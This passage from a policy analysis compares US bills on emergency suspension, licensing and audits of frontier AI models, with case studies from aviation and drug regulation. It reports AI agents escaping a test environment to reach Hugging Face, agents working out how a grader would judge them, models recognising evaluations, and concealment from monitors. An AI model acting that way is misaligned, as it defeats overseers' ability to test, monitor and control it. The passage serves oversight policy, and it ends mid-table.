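| Smallest harm | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; none for loss of control, concealment or resisting shutdown |
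| Companies | Any frontier developer | Those with at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | No expiry date |
| First appeal | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within 5 days |
| Court | After a final order | Petition within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

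*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. But some qualifying incidents involve no injury, such as a model pursuing a goal its developer never intended or hiding its actions from a monitor.

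It is unclear whether the exclusion for testing would cover the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode happened during "structured testing". Officials could answer that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents left the controlled environment. The bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as happening in such an environment, but it does not define other structured testing. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

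The Kill Switch Act, however, would do more to prepare companies. CISA would have to require them to be able to cut off particular accounts, users or patterns of use as well as the whole model. After an order, the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section doesn't require developers to preserve evidence. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out that no current law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down.

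Congress would need to amend the bills before passing both. The FRONTIER Act recognizes another law's power to act against an imminent catastrophic risk only if that law refers expressly to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. A developer could use that omission to challenge a Homeland Security order.

The SAFE AI Act draft, which its sponsors released on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend a model. In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs described the power as "targeted" and meant for a "serious and immediate danger". It would take effect long before most of the bill, so the Secretary could at first suspend a model without help from the government evaluators the bill would place inside companies. This is a reasonable stopgap, but the Secretary would make the first emergency decisions with weaker information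 than later ones.

The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act also include a power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had considered a similar power, with a right of challenge in federal court. Their talks had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

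### When an order would be worth its cost

Simple arithmetic shows how sure officials should be before they act. An order is worth its cost if

p × H × s > c × d

where p is the chance that the harm would occur without the order, H is the size of the harm in dollars, s is the share of the harm that the order would prevent, c is the value lost each day, and d is the number of days. The left side is the harm an order can be expected to avert, and the right side is what it costs.

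Suppose a hypothetical model could cause $50 billion in harm, and a suspension order would prevent 80% of it. That $50 billion is equivalent to about 3,800 deaths at roughly $13 million for each life saved, which is close to the figure the Transportation Department uses. If people and companies lose $100 million for every day the model is unavailable, a 45-day suspension costs $4.5 billion and could prevent up to $40 billion in harm. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of harm is above about 11%.

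| Order | Cost per day | Days | Share of harm prevented | Chance of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | $100 million | 45 | 80% | 11% |
| Full suspension | $100 million | 7 | 80% | 1.8% |
| Restriction costing 5% of the model's value | $5 million | 45 | 80% | 0.6% |
| The same restriction, half as effective | $5 million | 45 | 40% | 1.1% |

Even a half-effective restriction can be justified at a tenth of the chance of harm that would justify a full suspension. Moving from that restriction to a full suspension would cost another $4.3 billion and prevent another 40% of the harm, so the extra cost would be justified only if the chance of harm were above about 21%. Officials who have weak evidence should therefore begin with a narrow order and widen it if the evidence gets stronger.

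The statutory threshold looks odd because a 45-day suspension would cost more than it could save even if a $1 billion harm were certain. The narrow restriction would be worth its cost if that harm were at least about 28% likely. Section 8 requires a finding about the danger but does not tell the Secretary to weigh what users would lose. The Kill Switch Act comes closer, because it requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and Congress could add a similar requirement to section 8 in one sentence.

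A narrow order works only if the developer can carry it out, and Anthropic could not do so in June. The FRONTIER Act would therefore benefit from the Kill Switch Act's rule on controls for accounts and patterns of use.

The formula leaves out several things. Choosing between orders requires estimating p to within a few percentage points, which nobody can currently do for a frontier model. Attackers may switch to a competing model, which lowers s, and ordinary customers may switch too, which lowers c. Defenders who were using the model to find security flaws would also lose access, so a suspension can create some risk. An order may only postpone the harm unless the developer uses the time to fix the model. Companies that expect drastic orders may also report less, which would leave the government with less information in the next emergency.

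### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows that a regulator may be slow to use even a clear legal power. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 after delegating much of the detailed work to Boeing employees, as the law allowed. The aircraft's new flight-control program, MCAS, could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the design, and key FAA officials did not know how much it had changed.

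On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, but it did not ground the aircraft. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a permanent fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades, or roughly one every three years. The agency thought it had time to wait for Boeing's new software.

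The next crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the MAX on March 11. European regulators followed on March 12, the same day the head of the FAA said he saw no basis for a grounding. The United States grounded the plane on March 13, after satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths.

The mistake that cost lives was letting the plane keep flying in November and December, although those three days drew most of the criticism. The FAA had the power to ground it, knew about the fault and had itself estimated that more people would die. It also relied on Boeing to explain the system and repair it quickly. A Commerce Secretary would depend on the developer in much the same way unless investigators had direct access to the logs and the model.

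The grounding also lasted 20 months, far longer than expected. The FAA did not clear the aircraft to fly again until November 2020. In the example above, a full suspension of that length would cost about $60 billion, more than the harm it could prevent. Officials should probably assume that a repair will take longer than the developer promises.

### Vioxx and the power to suspend a drug

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. In November 2000, researchers published a trial of about 8,000 patients in which those on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. The FDA could not then simply order a new warning, and the label changed in April 2002 after long negotiations with Merck.

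Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it about doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then around 20 million Americans had taken it. A 2005 study led by the FDA scientist David Graham estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are common, so doctors could not tell which patients would have had one anyway. Only controlled trials could settle whether Vioxx raised the risk, and nobody runs comparable trials on frontier models before or after release.

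Since 1962, the US health secretary has been able to suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an "imminent hazard" to public health, with an expedited hearing afterward. The secretary must make the decision personally. By most accounts, a secretary has used this power against a drug only once, in July 1977, when Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of acid in the blood. He gave doctors up to 90 days to move patients to other treatments, and a federal judge refused to block the order.

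The power is rarely used, probably because a manufacturer that knows the secretary can act will usually withdraw a dangerous product when asked. Officials probably also find the power too drastic to use while the evidence is disputed, as it was with Vioxx for almost four years. Milder powers would help in such cases, and in 2007 Congress let the FDA require new warnings and further studies.

Section 8 has a close parallel in the health secretary's regulations, which also allow action before the final injury occurs, so the looser meaning of "imminent" has a precedent. But phenformin patients had other drugs to take and doctors had three months to switch them, while a Commerce Secretary facing a cyberattack might have only hours to act.

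### Where an emergency order would fail

The evidence may come too late for a suspension to prevent the harm, as it did in the July break-in. This problem could be worse in a biological attack because the attacker would use the model early in the preparations. If a model explained in March how to make a pathogen and someone released it in September, suspending the model in September would protect people only against later attackers.

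An order could also hurt people who depend on the model. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals postponed operations. A hospital or electric utility that relied on a frontier model every day could face similar trouble if the Secretary suspended the model overnight. Section 8 would allow, but not require, the Secretary to exempt such users or give them more time. The Kill Switch Act tells CISA, when it writes its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether developers should be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is often the best option if it does not have the same fault.

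The federal government would have little power to suspend a foreign model. The FRONTIER Act would nominally cover a foreign developer that does business in the United States. But a company with no American assets or staff could ignore the fines, and Washington would have to rely on sanctions, diplomacy or pressure on the American firms that host its models. By early August, officials and AI executives were debating whether to restrict Chinese models with publicly available weights, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Suspending an American model would also achieve less if an attacker could get similar help from a Chinese one.

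The power to suspend a model is most limited when the model's weights are already public. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week, someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

An emergency order would face the same problem. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them, but not a stranger who had downloaded the weights months earlier. The order would cover altered versions of the model, but only for the people it binds. The Kill Switch Act would be even narrower, since it covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. It might not cover a company that only published weights.

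Officials could still ask download sites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them. That would keep the model from casual users and slow some attackers. But anyone with a downloaded copy and suitable hardware could keep using it, and could retrain it to remove its safeguards for a small fraction of the original training cost.

The Secretary would therefore have to act before the developer published the weights. Section 8 would allow this if officials already had evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk. The July bill also treats the release of weights as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish its risk assessments by the time of release, but nobody in government would have to read them first.

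## Government approval before release

Under a licensing system, an official would have to read those assessments and approve the model before the developer could publish the weights or sell access. The developer would have to persuade officials that its model is safe enough. With an emergency order, officials must first find a danger, and a model already on sale stays on sale unless they act.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

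On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. He also wanted models tested for specific dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves, and checked by outside auditors. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued that Congress should regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. That September, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a framework for licensing advanced models.

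In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that abilities spread quickly once one company has them. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce the standards. One option for enforcement was to require a license to deploy a model, and perhaps to train one. They also warned that badly designed rules could slow innovation and favor large companies.

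Altman later changed his mind, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a middle position. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, he urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk before release. Under this proposal, developers would not need government approval.

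Some members of Congress kept working on the idea. In April 2024, Sen. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues proposed a license that would cover only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. A bill that followed in December, S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. It lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

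Hawley and Blumenthal's current proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could not release such a model without taking part in an Energy Department testing program. On request, it would have to hand over the model's code, training data, weights and design details. The department would run classified tests, using teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, to estimate how likely the model was to escape control, help an adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. It would then give the developer a formal report. The penalty for releasing a model without taking part would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

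The bill sets no pass mark, so this is not quite licensing. The tests could be a formality, because a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on every one. But the bill also sets no deadline for the tests and does not specify whether a developer that releases its model before they finish has "participated". An official could therefore delay a release indefinitely by asking for more material, and the bill gives the developer no way to appeal.

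Some of the definitions would also cause trouble if officials used them as a standard for approval. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system deviates from its operators' rules. A chatbot that wrote four paragraphs when its operator had set a limit of three would meet that definition. Such a broad definition matters little in a test report, but no model could pass a licensing test that used it.

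Anyone who takes steps to start a large training run must take part in the program, even before the ban on release applies. If the program had existed in the spring of 2026, the Energy Department could have asked to examine OpenAI's unreleased research model before the July break-in. The program would give the government copies of the most valuable software in the country, which would be a target for spies. The department is a sensible choice to hold them because its laboratories already guard nuclear weapons secrets.

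The program's main purpose is to gather evidence. Within 360 days of passage, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements, and update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), welcomes this plan because Congress would return to the subject better informed. MIRI also wants international coordination, because American tests would not restrain developers elsewhere.

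Opponents think the bill already goes too far. The libertarian magazine Reason predicted in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that this bill and a liability bill from Hawley would set back American AI and the economy. A year later the sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

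### The MONITOR Act and its rivals

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true license. According to Hashim and colleagues, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and have to approve each advanced model before release. Government-licensed outside auditors, called independent verification organizations, would do the testing. The government would therefore need fewer specialists of its own, but officials would rely on outside tests when deciding whether to approve a model.

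| Proposal | Who tests | What officials decide | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Nothing, if the developer takes part | Release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Whether to approve the model | Release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Whether to block the model | Internal use and release |
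| Sanders–Casar bill | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Whether to permit the work | Development of advanced AI |

The Sanders–Casar bill is the strictest. It would require a permit to build advanced models, and the new department could inspect all of a laboratory's physical and digital infrastructure. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for 10 years, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

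A license that covered only release would not have applied to the July break-in. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and groups ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding government standards. They also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

ARI had earlier objected that the July FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to release a dangerous model "in the hands of the developers". This is true of most releases, because the emergency power in section 8 covers only imminent catastrophic risks.

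### Deadlines and updates

A licensing law has to settle what happens when the reviewer misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make testing by CAISI mandatory before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

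American drug law once had the same weakness. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, the drug company Merrell applied to sell a sedative called thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor. She stopped the 60 days from running out by repeatedly telling Merrell that its application was incomplete. By the time Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States. Congress changed the law that October, and since then the FDA has had to approve a new drug before a manufacturer can sell it.

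An approval office needs enough money to review models on time. Without it, models may be released unreviewed if the office's silence counts as approval, or held up if silence counts as refusal. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting, by CAISI or by independent verification organizations, and calls CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic reviews. By comparison, a drug company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review a single application with clinical data, which is over a quarter of CAISI's budget.

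Updates are harder to handle than first releases. Developers retrain models, change their instructions, connect them to new tools and adjust their safeguards, sometimes every week. If every change needed a new license, the office would get more applications than it could handle. Safety fixes like Anthropic's new filter for Fable in June would also have to wait. But if only new models needed approval, a developer could get a license for a modest version and then improve it without review. The amount of computation an update uses is a poor guide to whether it matters, because a little extra training can add a dangerous skill.

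Two FDA rules could serve as models for a frontier license. A drug manufacturer can strengthen a safety warning at once and ask for approval afterward. Since 2022, the maker of a medical device has also been able to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA approves the plan, changes within its limits need no new application, which suits devices that contain AI. Under similar rules, a frontier developer could make safety repairs immediately and routine changes within an approved plan. It would need to run new tests only when its own measurements showed a large gain in a dangerous ability.

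### Two kinds of error

A licensing body can approve a model that later causes serious harm, or hold back one that would have been useful and safe. Better tests reduce both errors. If the tests stay the same, a stricter standard blocks more harmful models but also more useful and safe ones.

Suppose developers submit 40 models or major updates a year, and two of them are dangerous. The table shows what would happen under two hypothetical standards.

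| Standard | Dangerous models held back | Dangerous models approved | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of dangerous models, wrongly holds 10% of safe ones | 1.6 a year | 0.4 a year | 3.8 a year |
| Catches 95% of dangerous models, wrongly holds 25% of safe ones | 1.9 a year | 0.1 a year | 9.5 a year |

Under the stricter standard, the office would approve a dangerous model about once every ten years instead of once every two and a half. For each dangerous release it prevented, it would hold back another 19 safe models. That would be worthwhile if the dangerous model might kill thousands of people and the safe ones waited two weeks, but not if the delays lasted a year. Because most models are safe, about 70% of those held back would be safe even under the looser standard.

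Officials have reason to prefer the stricter standard regardless of the figures. When a bad approval harms people, the victims can be identified and can sue, and Congress will hold hearings. People who would have benefited from a delayed product usually never find out. When the FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors in 1981, officials predicted that it would save thousands of lives a year. Critics replied that thousands must have died in each earlier year that American doctors had lacked it, but nobody could identify them. Similarly, a hospital whose computers are hacked will not know that a model still under review could have found the security flaw first.

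The harm from delaying approval is sometimes visible. In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes to approval. Frontier developers are rich and have the president's attention, so they will certainly complain about delays. Their complaints may be self-interested, but they make an AI licensing office less likely to ignore needless delays for long.

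### What drug approval has cost and saved

The 1962 law also required manufacturers to prove that a drug works, usually through controlled trials. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the law's effect. American companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used a statistical model built from the earlier period, based mainly on the size of the drug market, to estimate that about as many drugs would have appeared as before if the law had not passed. He therefore attributed virtually the whole fall to the law.

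He also found little sign that the law kept useless drugs off the market. If it had, sales of drugs from before 1962 should have dropped more steeply than sales of later drugs as doctors found out which ones did not work. He calculated that the law's net cost to patients was equal to a tax of 5% to 10% on everything they spent on drugs.

The main criticism is that Peltzman attributed every change after the law to the law itself. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where rules were looser. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On that evidence, American regulation explains roughly a twofold fall,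 and scientific or economic changes that affected both countries explain the rest.

Peltzman probably also underestimated the benefit. The law made the FDA review drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had reached decisions on nearly all of 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, about three in ten, ineffective. Patients had been paying for these drugs, sometimes instead of a treatment that worked.

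The 1962 law therefore probably reduced the number of useful new drugs, though by much less than Peltzman estimated. Its largest burden came from the trials needed to prove that drugs worked, and no major AI licensing proposal would require a developer to prove that its model is useful.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines, such as deciding 90% of standard applications within 12 months. Typical approval times fell from more than two years to about one. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Sun, 2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from earlier access. As an extreme upper limit on the harm from faster review, it counted the years of life lost to drugs that manufacturers later withdrew for safety reasons, which came to about 56,000.

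However, deadlines were linked to safety problems. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the last two months before a deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five times higher for these drugs than for others. The estimate rests on few withdrawals, and FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012. Reviewers with too little time may approve drugs they would otherwise have questioned. Funding more reviewers would probably be a safer way to speed up an AI office's reviews than setting a deadline alone.

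### Medical devices and reactors

The FDA regulates medical devices in three classes, from simple items such as bandages to high-risk implants such as heart valves. Ariel Dora Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device with later applicants. The pioneers waited 34% longer for approval, or about 7.2 months, which Stern valued at 7% or more of the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers.

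Approvals became much faster once the FDA had published clear guidelines for a type of device, and the novelty of the technology did not explain most of the delay. Much of it seems to have come from officials and companies working out what evidence was needed. Every frontier model with a new ability would raise the same question. Developers would wait less if the office published its methods in advance, even if it kept the test questions secret.

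*Regulating the Innovators* (2023), by the economist Parker Rogers, compares types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lighter class with similar types whose class did not change. After a move from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications for new devices roughly tripled relative to the comparison group. Rates of death and serious injury from faulty devices did not measurably rise, and in some groups they fell. Rogers thinks this is partly because companies with less regulation faced more lawsuits. Approval in the strictest class shields a manufacturer from many claims under state law, so a company that loses this protection has more reason to prevent injuries.

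This is good evidence that some approval rules do more harm than good. It is weaker evidence about the most dangerous products, because the FDA chose which types to move and presumably picked those it already understood. Light review of a new implant can lead to harm. The FDA cleared a metal hip joint from DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, without requiring a clinical trial because it resembled earlier devices. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide and many had failed early.

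Opponents of licensing often point to nuclear power. Licensing made reactors more expensive, but nobody has shown that it was the main reason utilities stopped building them. American utilities ordered about 250 reactors before 1979 and canceled roughly half. Regulators' changing demands forced builders to redo finished work, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but orders had collapsed before the accident because interest rates were high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities expected. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that most of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules and poor productivity on building sites both contributed. The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia were licensed in 2012 under a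 simplified procedure, but still started about seven years late at more than twice the planned cost.

### How a model differs from a drug

In some ways an AI model is easier to review than a drug. A drug trial needs volunteers and often takes years, while testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and get results in days. A failed test in a properly sealed environment also injures nobody. A model review could therefore plausibly take only a few weeks.

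The most important difference is that tests can establish less about a frontier model than about a drug. A drug's composition is fixed, and researchers choose beforehand which outcome a trial will measure, such as the number of heart attacks within two years. A frontier model has no fixed list of uses. Customers will connect it to tools and instructions that the testers never saw, and these may give it abilities it lacked during the review. Tests can prove that a model is able to help with a particular attack, but they cannot easily rule this out, because a failed attempt may mean only that the testers did not ask in the right way.

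Suppose testers try 10,000 times to get forbidden help from a model, and every attempt fails. If the safeguards fail on a fraction r of such attempts, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent attempts is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If each attempt has probability r of succeeding, the chance that n independent attempts all fail drops below 5% when rn is larger than about 3. After 10,000 failed attempts, testers can therefore be 95% confident only that r is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If users later made 10 million similar attempts, up to 3,000 could succeed. Drug regulators have the same problem, because a trial of 3,000 patients with no case of a rare reaction cannot rule out a rate of nearly one in 1,000.

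The figures for a model are more worrying than they would be for a drug. A person who finds a way around a model's safeguards can post it online for everyone to use, whereas one patient's bad reaction to a drug does not cause another's. Attackers also choose their attempts deliberately, so a random sample of prompts is a poor guide to those attempts. The weeks of testing before Fable's launch did not find the method described in the Amazon researchers' report.

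Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and humans scored 0.92. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

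A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily cheat on it, but current models are much more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in July OpenAI's agents spent much of their effort working out how a grader would judge them. The FDA can assume that a drug will act as it did in the trial, because a drug cannot recognize a test and manufacturers must make tablets that match the ones tested. A licensing office could not assume this about a model, so it would need realistic tests, records of the model's reasoning and continued monitoring after release.

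Tests before release are still useful. They are quite good at showing what a model can do when it follows testers' instructions, and dangerous skill at hacking or biology is a reason for caution even if the safeguards seem strong. But tests are much worse at showing that the safeguards will hold. Officials should therefore base a license on whether the remaining risk is acceptable and be able to revise that decision, and an approved developer should not be able to treat the license as proof of safety.

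### Narrower forms of approval

One answer supporters of licensing give to the worry about delay is to review only a few dangerous abilities. Under Romney's 2024 proposal, officials would have judged only whether a model had adequate safeguards against four listed risks, not its accuracy, its politics or its effect on jobs. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, includes the erosion of competition and of "healthy labor markets" among the incidents to test for. No laboratory test could measure that, and a president could use such a vague standard to punish a company he disliked. The narrow list is the better basis for a license, although it could miss a danger nobody anticipated.

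Supporters also propose staged release, in which a developer first gives the model to a small group, such as companies that defend networks, and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Romney's proposal would have used tiers of license to control how widely a developer could share a model. Staged release resembles the phases of a drug trial, and it makes delay less harmful because the users with the most to gain get access early. The government's informal clearance of GPT-5.6 was also staged, but there were no published criteria for moving from one stage to the next. A small group of trusted users will also reveal little about misuse, since none of them is trying to commit a crime.

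Staged release helps only while the developer can still withdraw the model. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so the case for requiring approval beforehand is strongest when a developer plans to publish them. A law could require approval only before a developer published the weights of a model that had shown one of the listed dangerous abilities. After mandatory tests, developers could sell access to models that stayed on their own computers, though the government could still issue an emergency order. Most releases would not need approval under such a law, but it would mainly affect developers that publish their weights, and their customers could switch to Chinese models that no American office had reviewed.

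## Standing safety duties and outside audits

If most releases needed no approval, the public would depend on how closely developers monitored their models, how well they secured the weights, and whether they allowed outside audits. The FRONTIER Act would turn much of this into standing safety duties that cover internal use as well as sales.

### Three tiers of developer

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives larger developers more duties. Its financial thresholds count a company together with its affiliates. The duties accumulate, so a very large developer has all the duties in the table.

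| Tier | Threshold | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model at deployment; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; report risks from internal use |
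| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment |

Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsored the bill with Obernolte, said "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is reasonable for a small company that could not afford a permanent team of auditors. But a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. If it used its models only internally, it would not have to publish a report on them. It would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders. Congress could close this gap by applying the upper tiers to companies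 that meet either the revenue or the spending threshold.

Registration would be a light duty. A large developer would file a list of its owners, offices and emergency contacts with the Under Secretary for AI Security and pay a fee. Officials could not refuse a registration, as they could a license application.

### The safety framework

A large developer would have a year after the bill passes to publish its safety framework. The framework would have to explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, protects model weights and responds to incidents. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model could help someone with basic training make a known pathogen. The framework would then have to explain how the company tests for that ability and how it uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally.

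The leading developers already publish frameworks like this, but the bill would require large developers to "implement" and "comply with" their own or pay up to $1 million a day. Suppose OpenAI's framework had said that a test must stop if agents take over a server. Resuming the test on July 7 without meeting the framework's conditions would then have been a violation, days before the agents reached Hugging Face.

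A company can get around such a duty by promising very little. Bullock writes that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, complies with California's law by publishing a bare, general framework, and that the state has no realistic way to make it write a better one. The FRONTIER Act would address this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The duty's effect would depend largely on those requirements.

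A developer could also loosen its framework when a promise became inconvenient. The bill would require it to publish a justification for any significant change, but would give it 30 days after the change to do so. A company could drop a safeguard, release a model and explain itself a month later. Requiring the justification before the change would be better, with an exception for urgent improvements.

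### Compliance and adequacy

Every year, a large developer would have to hire a third party to audit whether it had followed its framework. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would get access to records, staff and systems, though the developer could require the auditor to work on the premises and copy nothing. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

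Such an audit shows whether a developer keeps its promises, but a developer could pass by following a weak framework. The bill therefore also requires very large developers to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

To get a license, a verification organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the organization had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The organization could keep its license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This rule is clever because it gives the organization a strong reason to document the problems it finds.

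However, the bill weakens another incentive to be careful, the threat of lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed organization only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since no small firm could insure itself against a disaster that killed thousands. But the bill's protection would leave the Under Secretary as almost the only check on a careless organization.

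It is also unclear who would do the audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column about the state's audit law, says the law describes a profession that does not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. That would require an agency able to hire the necessary experts, although a private industry would have to find the same people.

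The July bill would take a long time to produce its first assessment. If it became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. Very large developers would then have a year from the first license to hire an organization, whose first report could come six months after that. The bill sets no deadline for issuing the first license, but even if the Under Secretary issued it on the day the rules were due, the first report might not arrive until February 2029.

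### One assessment, step by step

After that, a verification organization would have to report at least every six months. The table shows the timeline for a report dated June 1 if each step is taken on the last permitted day.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
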